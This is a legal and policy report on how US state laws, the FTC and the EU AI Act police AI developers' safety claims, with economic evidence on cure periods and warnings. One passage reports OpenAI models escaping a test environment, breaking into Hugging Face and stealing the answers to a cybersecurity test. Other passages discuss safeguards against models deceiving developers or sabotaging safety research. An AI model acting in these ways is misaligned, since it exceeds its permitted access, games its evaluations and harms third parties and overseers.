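The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accused the FTC of wrongly assuming in its proposal that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gave the example of facial recognition, which needs extra training to work equally well on Black and white faces. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the policy would make the FTC a judge of which outputs are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment. The International Center for Law & Economics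 said it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both the state and the FTC, which weakens the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it would be guidance, and a company that steered its model without disclosing it would normally face an order for the first offence and no fine. But a company already under an order like Workado's could be fined up to $53,088 for each accuracy claim that undisclosed steering made misleading.

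## Frontier developers' safety statements under state and European law

The FTC's test for misleading claims is poorly suited to promises that mainly protect people other than the developer's customers, such as a promise to keep a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. Three US states have passed laws that cover such promises. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three prohibit AI developers from misleading people about their models' most serious risks, and none gives a developer time to correct a misleading statement before the state can sue.

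### What the three laws forbid

The laws apply to companies that train, or start to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and has more duties.

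Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

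These laws would not cover Workado's accuracy figure or a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. A chatbot could harm thousands of users one at a time without causing a single incident with 50 victims.

The ban covers a narrow subject, but within it, the ban applies to more statements than consumer law does. It doesn't mention buyers or advertisements, so a false statement in an interview or a letter to a senator could break it. The laws don't define "materially", and the FTC's focus on the buyer's decision makes little sense for a statement about engineered viruses. Courts will need another test, perhaps whether the truth would have changed how officials or outside experts responded.

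All three laws exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company tests its model competently, announces that the model can't help anyone design a pathogen, and learns six months later that a clever user has found a way. The announcement was probably reasonable. If the company had run no tests, its sincerity would not be enough. An honest mistake is no defence to a charge of deceptive advertising, so these laws give developers more protection than advertising law gave Workado. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exception among the amendments that softened SB 53.

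The ban also gives developers a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, because an executive who never discusses it can't misstate it. Large developers must still publish their frameworks and a report on each new model, but no law requires anyone to give interviews, so the public may hear less from the people who know the models best.

### Penalties without a right to cure

The three laws differ mainly in their dates and penalties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill that settled the RAISE Act's final form, sets New York's, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets Illinois's.

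| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading statements applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
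| Right to cure | None | None | None |

Earlier versions of the laws had much higher penalties. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million. New York cut its figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The smallest company that can owe a penalty earns $1 million in about 17 hours. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The laws don't explain how to count violations, so a company that repeated a false statement in ten documents might owe one penalty or ten.

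The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but only large developers can owe a penalty. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore lie about its model's ability to help build a weapon, break the law in all three states, and owe nothing under any of these acts. Each state could still try to sue under its general consumer law. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the other two states have the same rule.

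None of the laws requires the attorney general to send a notice first, as Texas does, or blocks a suit if the company corrects its statement, though an attorney general may still choose to give a warning. In New York and Illinois, quick correction does reduce the penalty in one minor case. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its addresses, owners and contact people, and if it gives false information there, it can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error. The laws guarantee no similar reduction to a developer that corrects a false description of a weapons test.

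### How a published plan becomes a testable claim

The largest AI companies published safety frameworks before any state required them to. At that time, a company that ignored its framework broke a promise but usually didn't break the law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities, what precautions follow, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

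If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then releases one model without the test, it violates SB 53. The state would not have to argue that the promise mattered to subscribers, as it would under consumer law. The company must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. If the company implies in that report that the test took place, it has also made a misleading statement and could owe a second penalty.

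SB 53's good-faith exception excuses a company for saying that it complied with its own framework if it sincerely and reasonably misread the framework, but the law does not excuse the failure to comply. The same is true in New York and Illinois.

However, developers choose what to promise. A company that commits itself to "appropriate safeguards" gives the state almost nothing to test, so the duty to comply encourages vague drafting. New York's version may help a little. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the developer describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. An attorney general could cite that wording against a framework that lacks specifics.

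Developers may also change their frameworks, and after a material change they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Read literally, this rule would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day and tell the public four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the model against a framework the company had already abandoned. The state could argue that a developer has to comply with the framework it has published, but no court seems to have settled the point.

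Evidence that a company broke its framework will often be inside the company. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

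### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

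OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company has treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it took the cautious option because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations and OpenAI could not rule it out.

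Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without safeguards. The company had safeguards against people misusing the model, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to its advanced abilities. The Midas Project's accusation concerned safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group claimed that the framework requires these safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity ability and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

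OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra precautions apply only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the system card. It was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

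Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release in any case. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's most awkward point is that it treated two similar doubts differently. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because its tests did not demonstrate it. The framework may set different standards of proof for the two, in which case OpenAI followed it. But OpenAI also advertises in the system card that the model can take on "long-running tasks". A task can run for hours and still fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range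 autonomy, but outsiders can't check that without knowing where the company draws the line.

If California sued, it could argue that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, and the case would depend on what the framework meant in February. The state could also argue that OpenAI misled the public by saying it had complied. OpenAI would have a better defence against that charge, because the good-faith exception protects a reasonable reading of the framework even if it turns out to be wrong. The state might also treat the system card's explanation as a material change to the framework, in which case OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a revised version with its reasons.

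California had not announced such a suit by early December 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment. They reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the model behind the breach "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). The breach makes OpenAI's February defence hard to reuse for the newer models, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the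 same ability five months earlier.

Several experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but he acknowledged some doubt because the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but it promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

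Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, including OpenAI's, which Nolan describes as a voluntary commitment because OpenAI chose its contents. If the models did reach the Critical level, continuing to develop them without the framework's safeguards could violate SB 53.

### What a correction could mean after a release

If California's attorney general decided that OpenAI had broken its framework, the company would probably offer to correct the violation, because the penalty depends on severity. The easiest correction would be to rewrite the framework so that the disputed safeguards clearly apply only to models with long-range autonomy. That would clarify what OpenAI promises for its next model, but GPT-5.3-Codex was released under the old text.

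A more useful correction would be to add the missing safeguards, which OpenAI can do even after a release because it runs the model itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send risky requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that is weaker at hacking. OpenAI could also add monitoring for deceptive behaviour or withdraw the model. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't change or withdraw the copies people already have.

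A company cannot keep a promise to do something before releasing a model once the model is out. If it runs the missing test a month late and the model passes, the public learns that the release was harmless, but the company could not have known that at release.

The precautions that Midas asked about are partly meant for models that a developer uses heavily in its own research. If such a model had sabotaged a safety experiment during the weeks it was unmonitored, a monitor added later would not find the damage. The company would have to search its records of the model's work, if it had kept them.

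A state adding a cure period to these laws would therefore have to separate the two kinds of violation. A developer can correct a wrong sentence in a report within 60 days, but it can only limit the consequences of a release made without the promised test.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

SB 53 does not cover harm to individual users, so states that object to how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's safety have turned to older laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

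PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including claims under the state's deceptive practices law and for negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida also treats ChatGPT as a defective product and a public nuisance, which The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls an unusual approach. The suit therefore depends less on proving a particular misleading statement, because a product can be defective even if its maker described it honestly.

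Florida is seeking an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Decoder reports that Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions. Each billion would require 100,000 violations at the maximum rate, so the state would presumably have to count users or conversations rather than advertisements.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Texas filed its own suit nine days later. No court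 appears to have decided whether any of these claims are true.

The states could have pressed OpenAI to correct its statements before suing. Uthmeier came closest to explaining why Florida sued when he accused the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", as quoted by Fortune (2026). If OpenAI had already ignored warnings, there would be little point in sending another. Revising a web page also could not undo the alleged harms. Florida's remedies cover past conduct, whereas a cure would mainly have changed OpenAI's future statements.

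States sometimes start with a demand rather than a lawsuit. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a demand can prompt a company to correct itself, but unlike a Texas cure notice, it doesn't start a fixed period for correction or protect a company that complies from being sued.

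### Europe's year without fines

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, delayed fines for all developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

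The European Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties started, so for those models the Act postpones the duties as well as the fines.

This delay was closer to a deferred sanction, since the Act had already set the fine and a developer that corrected a breach by August 2026 would probably never owe it. It was not a cure period, because it ran for all developers at once and required no notice. Authorities can more easily punish a breach that continued past that date than one that ended before it, because they generally can't apply a penalty to conduct from before the penalty was available.

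The Commission was lenient in that first year towards companies that signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. It promised in 2025 to treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. That was reasonable for companies building new procedures, but it also meant that a signatory could announce its commitment to the code before carrying it out. Consumers and business customers had no promise that the announcement would be accurate.

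In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would delay many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal kept August 2026 as the date from which developers of general-purpose models could be fined. No public sign of such a fine had appeared by early December 2026, but four months is a short time for an investigation, a hearing and a decision.

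### Misleading the Commission and misleading the public

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's $1 million for one violation. Grounds for a fine include breaching the Act, refusing to give the Commission access to a model, and answering its request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake made with reasonable care would not lead to a fine, much as under the American good-faith exception.

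But this rule covers only what a developer tells the Commission. If a company publicly claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but gives the Commission test results that show the opposite, it has misled the public without breaking the rule. Authorities could pursue the public claim under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if it was likely to affect consumers' decisions, a requirement that SB 53 avoids. A company that sends the Commission false test results can be fined under the AI Act even if it says nothing in public.

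Under the European approach, the Commission can ask a developer a precise question and then evaluate the model itself. This makes it easier to establish that an answer was false than to decide how the public understood a press release. However, outsiders don't see the question or the answer, whereas a group such as the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework with its published system card.

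The Act also allows for commitments like those the Italian authority accepted from DeepSeek. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers measures during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This covers only models with systemic risk and only measures to reduce that risk, so a promise to put a clearer warning under a chat window would normally fall outside it.

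The Act is less clear than Italian law about broken commitments. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine, and it allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested. It doesn't specifically mention breaking a commitment that the developer itself offered. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is equivalent to a requested measure, but a developer could reasonably dispute this.

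## What cure periods and deferred penalties did in other fields

The AI laws and settlements are too recent to show whether giving developers time to correct a claim makes them more careful. Older fields offer more evidence, mainly pollution control, data privacy and corporate crime. Economists who study these fields usually start by asking whether violations are profitable.

### When a misleading claim pays

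Suppose a firm advertises a false accuracy figure for 24 months and earns an extra $100,000 a month in profit, or $2.4 million in total. The regulator then has a 50% chance of discovering the truth, and the fine is $5 million.

If the regulator fines the firm immediately, a 50% chance of detection and a $5 million fine make the expected fine $2.5 million. That is $100,000 more than the claim earns, so the firm does better with an honest figure. But the claim would be profitable if the chance of detection fell below 48%.

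Under a guaranteed cure period for first violations, the expected fine is zero, because a firm that is caught can take down the figure and owe nothing. It keeps the $2.4 million, and if it has 60 days and waits until the last day, it earns about $200,000 more. Raising the fine to $50 million would make no difference to a first violation, because the firm would never pay it.

The threat of a fine begins after the notice. Suppose the regulator checks the firm six months later and has a four-in-five chance of catching a relapse. By going back to the false figure, the firm would earn $600,000 before the check but face an expected fine of $4 million. A relapse would lose money on average even if the check had only a one-in-eight chance of catching it.

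| Firm's choice | Profit from the claim | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, immediate fine | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |
| False claim, guaranteed cure period | $2.4 million | $0 |
| Relapse for six months after notice | $0.6 million | $4 million |

The example assumes that the firm cares only about money, knows the chance of detection and keeps its earnings when caught. It also leaves out legal fees, private lawsuits and bad publicity, any of which might deter a firm even with a cure period. Refunds would help only partly, because a firm that had to return the whole $2.4 million whenever the regulator caught it would still keep the money half the time.

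For relapses, the most important assumption is that the firm gets only one cure. If it can cure again, as the Texas AI act may allow, the expected fine for a relapse also falls to zero.

A firm that makes an honest mistake isn't weighing a gain against a fine. It will probably correct its figure when somebody shows that it is wrong, so punishing it then achieves little. But the prospect of a fine might have made it check earlier. A firm that sees a one in ten chance that its figure is wrong, and so faces an expected fine of $250,000, would find it worth paying $100,000 for a test. If a cure period is guaranteed, the firm can skip the test and wait to see whether the regulator complains.

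Immediate fines can also deter firms from making true claims. A small company that would earn only $200,000 from the same doubtful figure would do better to drop it, even though the figure is probably right. The case for a cure period is therefore strongest when a claim is expensive to check in advance and easy to correct later.

### Why regulators warn first

This arithmetic follows a standard economic model. In its simplest form, set out by Heyes (2000) in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a firm obeys a rule only if obeying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. The model predicts that polluters will ignore much environmental law, because agencies rarely inspect or fine them. Yet firms seem to comply much of the time. Heyes and Rickman (1999) tried to explain this puzzle, known as the Harrington paradox, in *Regulatory dealing*.

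Some of the compliance may not be real. Heyes points out that agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they can show otherwise. He cites a 1979 US General Accounting Office report, which estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually were. The same caution applies to any regulator's figure for "cured" violations.

Harrington's 1988 model explains why a firm may obey a rule even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of obeying. The regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. It moves a firm it catches into the strict group, and a firm there that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back. The chance of returning to the lenient group gives firms in the strict group an extra reason to obey, an effect economists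 call leverage.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 Purdue University students, who played for real money. In one version, obeying cost 200 points a round. The lenient group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group had a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, less than the cost of obeying, so a student who compared only those two amounts would cheat.

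But a student who passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one, where a student who cheated lost an average of 10 points a round in fines. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another. By the paper's formulas, a student who started in the strict group and always cheated would lose 1,500 points on average, while one who obeyed in the strict group and cheated only in the lenient one would lose about 880.

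The students responded to leverage, but far less sharply than the model predicts. Students in the strict group cheated 37% of the time when passing an inspection gave them a 90% chance of release, and 49% when it gave them a 10% chance. The model predicts 0% and 100%. Students in the lenient group cheated 89% of the time when the chance of release was 90%.

Harrington's model gives only limited support for cure periods, because leverage works mainly on firms that the regulator has already caught. With these costs, a perfectly calculating firm would spend about 69% of its time in the lenient group and cheat whenever it was there. That is better than a firm that never obeys, but it is a poor result for customers who rely on the first advertisement. Leverage also requires the regulator to inspect a firm more often or fine it more heavily after a warning, so a cure notice that does neither creates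 no leverage.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. Heyes and Rickman offered another explanation, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

### Warnings and a regulator's budget

Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, defend warnings on different grounds. Norway's pollution authority nearly always sent a violator a letter first and hardly ever imposed a severe penalty. Their explanation is that prosecution costs money, so a regulator with a fixed budget can punish a few violators heavily or many lightly. If too many firms break the rules at once, the penalty for each becomes too small to deter them, and everyone breaks the rules the next year.

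Their numerical example has 1,000 firms. Obeying costs each firm $20,000, the regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and each dollar it spends on a case produces $2 in penalties. With 10 violators, it can spend $10,000 on each and impose a penalty of $20,000, just enough to make obeying worthwhile. With 11, the penalty falls to about $18,200, less than the cost of obeying.

If each firm that tries to obey has a 0.8% chance of failing by accident, an average of eight of the 1,000 firms will fail each year, but in 18% of years (the paper calls them periods) more than ten will. A regulator that prosecutes every failure loses control in those years, so its chance of keeping control for 15 years in a row is below 5%. Once all 1,000 firms violate, the regulator needs more than $10 million to make its threat credible again.

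When the regulator issues warnings first, it prosecutes only firms that fail both before and after a warning in the same year. That happens to about one firm in 15,600, so the chance of more than ten such cases is practically zero. The regulator saves its money for firms that refuse to comply, and the threat of prosecution stays believable.

Firms in this model don't exploit the warning by waiting for it, because a firm that waits must still pay the $20,000 to comply, plus the cost of proving that it has. This assumes that the regulator audits every firm every year. If it audited only half of them, a firm that waited would have an even chance of never paying. With a proof cost of $1,000, waiting would cost $10,500 on average, against $20,000 for complying at once. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem.

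So their argument supports warnings for rules that a regulator can check everywhere, such as whether a chatbot displays a notice about errors. It supports them much less for accuracy claims, which a regulator can check only by testing the product or reading the company's files.

### Fuel tanks in Manitoba

In the Canadian province of Manitoba, operators of petroleum storage sites had to compare their fuel deliveries and sales with what was left in the tank. Most of the sites had tanks that can leak into groundwater. Eckert and Eckert (2009), in *The geographic distribution of environmental inspections*, counted 2,781 warnings for violations found in inspections of these records and only 88 tougher responses, such as tickets or prosecutions, so 97% of the responses were warnings. Even when the inspection concerned a leak or spill, 80% of violations led only to a warning.

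In *Inspections, warnings, and compliance* (2004), Eckert used the province's records from 1983 to 1998 to test whether this worked. She estimated each site's chance of inspection from its characteristics and past violations, then compared that chance with how often the site broke the rules. As Harrington's model predicts, a past warning made an inspection more likely, and sites with a higher chance of inspection committed fewer violations. However, Eckert found that the deterrent effect was small.

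The inspection figures help to explain why. The data for 1981 to 1998 contain 222,592 quarterly observations of sites, of which 7,169 included an inspection. At that rate, an average site would have gone nearly eight years between inspections. Inspectors recorded at least one violation in 3,036 quarters, or about four for every ten with an inspection, though they may have chosen sites they already suspected.

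Eckert's study shows that a regulator that rarely prosecutes can still influence firms a little, as long as a warning brings the inspector back sooner. It doesn't show that immediate fines would have worked less well, because Manitoba gave nearly everyone a warning and Eckert couldn't compare the two.

Eckert and Eckert also found that warnings can deter violations at neighbouring sites. Until 1991, a single officer in Winnipeg inspected the whole province and saved travel by visiting several sites in a town. In those years, an operator was less likely to break the rules if more of the other sites in town had recently been caught. Warnings can only have this effect if other firms hear about them, so keeping cure notices private weakens their deterrent effect.

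### What privacy regulators found

State privacy laws are a closer comparison for misleading claims, because many violations are faulty statements on a company's website. California began enforcing its Consumer Privacy Act on 1 July 2020. The attorney general had to give a business 30 days to cure a violation before suing for up to $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional (Hutnik and Schneider, 2021, *CCPA Update*).

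After a year of CCPA enforcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses that had received a notice had corrected the problem within 30 days. JD Supra quotes him as saying the other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. Bonta praised the cure notices, according to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. His office published about 30 examples, from dating services to car sellers. ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the "Cure" Period* (2021) noted that the state had not publicly fined anyone.

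The 75% figure is good evidence that notices work on the firms that get them. We can infer little about deterrence from it, because it counts careless firms together with any that had deliberately waited for a notice. It also leaves out firms that broke the law but never got a notice from the state, and firms that relapsed later.

The notices eventually led to a penalty. In August 2022 Bonta announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had allegedly sold customers' data without telling them. The case grew out of a sweep of more than 100 notices, according to Byte Back (2022). Sephora had 30 days to cure the alleged violations and, in the state's view, did not.

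By then, California's voters had already decided to end the guaranteed cure period. Dechert's *It's a Wrap* describes the ballot measure they approved in November 2020, which left cure periods to the attorney general's discretion from 2023. The vote came eight months before Bonta published his figure, so failure was not the reason the state dropped the guarantee. The previous attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had objected to the guarantee on principle. In 2019 he called it a free pass for companies and backed an unsuccessful bill to remove it.

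A discretionary cure period can deter some false claims that a guaranteed one would not. If the firm with the false accuracy figure thinks it has an even chance of getting a cure, its expected fine is $1.25 million instead of zero. That wouldn't deter it from making a claim worth $2.4 million, but it would deter a firm that expected to earn $1 million from its claim. California has continued to reach settlements since the change, including one for $1.4 million with the games company Jam City, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Company* (2025).

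Connecticut's privacy law took effect in July 2023, with a 60-day right to cure violations whenever the attorney general thought a cure possible. In the first six months, the office sent over a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024). Some policies didn't mention Connecticut residents' rights at all, and others had broken links.

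Connecticut's legislature had asked the Attorney General's office how many privacy violations companies had cured, and the office couldn't say. Many companies had acted quickly, but some of the fixes were inadequate and every case needed further correspondence. By April 2025 the office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies, in three rounds. Nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply, according to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). But the notices had not persuaded other companies to check their own policies. The office was still finding policies with "glaring facial deficiencies", some of which had not been updated for years.

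Connecticut's right to cure ended on 31 December 2024. The legislature had set that date in the original 2022 law, before anyone had received a notice, evidently to help businesses through the law's first 18 months. The attorney general may still offer a cure but no longer has to, and can consider factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and whether the violation was probably caused by a human or technical error.

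The office now sends notices to companies whose privacy policies don't match what they do with data, according to Singer, Hutnik and DeLorimier's *Connecticut's Privacy Report Highlights Rising Expectations for Businesses* (2026). These cases are harder, and they resemble false capability claims, because the office has to look at the company's conduct as well as its website. The legislature also asked for another count, of notices and cures concerning minors' privacy, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report* (2026).

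Texas put no end date on the 30-day cure period in its privacy law. The law's text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure* (2024), contains no explanation. The legislature probably saw the cure period as a permanent part of its bargain with business, since it wrote a longer one into the AI act two years later. Both laws require a company to document its cure, which makes falsely claiming one riskier but doesn't make the first violation more expensive.

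Businesses have a reasonable case for cure periods. Privacy laws are new, vary by state and contain terms that lawyers dispute. Small firms in particular can break them by accident, for example with a dead link. Connecticut's results support the argument that firms will cooperate if given the chance. Some companies improved their policies beyond what the notices required, and at least one made changes even though it said the law didn't yet apply to it.

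Attorneys general reply that a guaranteed cure uses up staff and gives firms a reason to wait. In early 2024, Connecticut's privacy team had six lawyers and also handled some 1,800 data breach reports a year. For each cure notice, the team had to check the company's corrections, write back and check again. It couldn't read every company's privacy policy, so most firms could reasonably expect never to hear from it. Nyborg and Telle's defence of warnings is weakest in this situation.

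Connecticut's approach to late breach reports looks like a better use of a warning. Companies have 60 days to tell the state and affected residents about a data breach, and the state has sent dozens of letters to companies that took too long. A company that is late again after receiving a letter may face a higher penalty, because the state can treat the second delay as wilful. The letter thus moves the company into something like Harrington's strict group.

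### Boeing and the sanction that never came

In each of these fields, a warning needs a real threat of a penalty behind it. Boeing's agreement with the US Department of Justice tested whether the government would carry out a deferred sanction against a very large company.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. According to the Justice Department, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides what training pilots need. They concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

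In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years and then drop it if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing had to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud, report on its progress and cooperate with investigators. It also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The agreement deferred a possible criminal conviction but not these payments.

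The department set the penalty at its estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. That was low by the standard of the arithmetic above, because a penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to be caught. Boeing's larger losses came from the compensation, the grounding of the aircraft and the damage to its reputation.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and worked under an independent monitor for three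 years.

The threat seemed to have worked until December 2024, when Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of how the government meant to choose the monitor and partly because the deal gave the court too small a role. The case was set for trial in June 2025, but the department, now under a new administration, signed an agreement not to prosecute and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay the additional $243.6 million, put another $444.5 million into a fund for the families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. It would hire its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

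O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He did not think dismissal served the public interest, but concluded he had no power to refuse it merely because he would have decided differently.

The breach cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, by the government's count. The department could also argue that a certain payment was better than an uncertain trial, since a jury in 2022 had acquitted the only person charged over the deception, a former Boeing chief technical pilot. Many relatives of the victims objected that the company had escaped the one consequence it had been threatened with. They had a point, because Boeing paid to avoid a conviction and other companies can see how much it paid.

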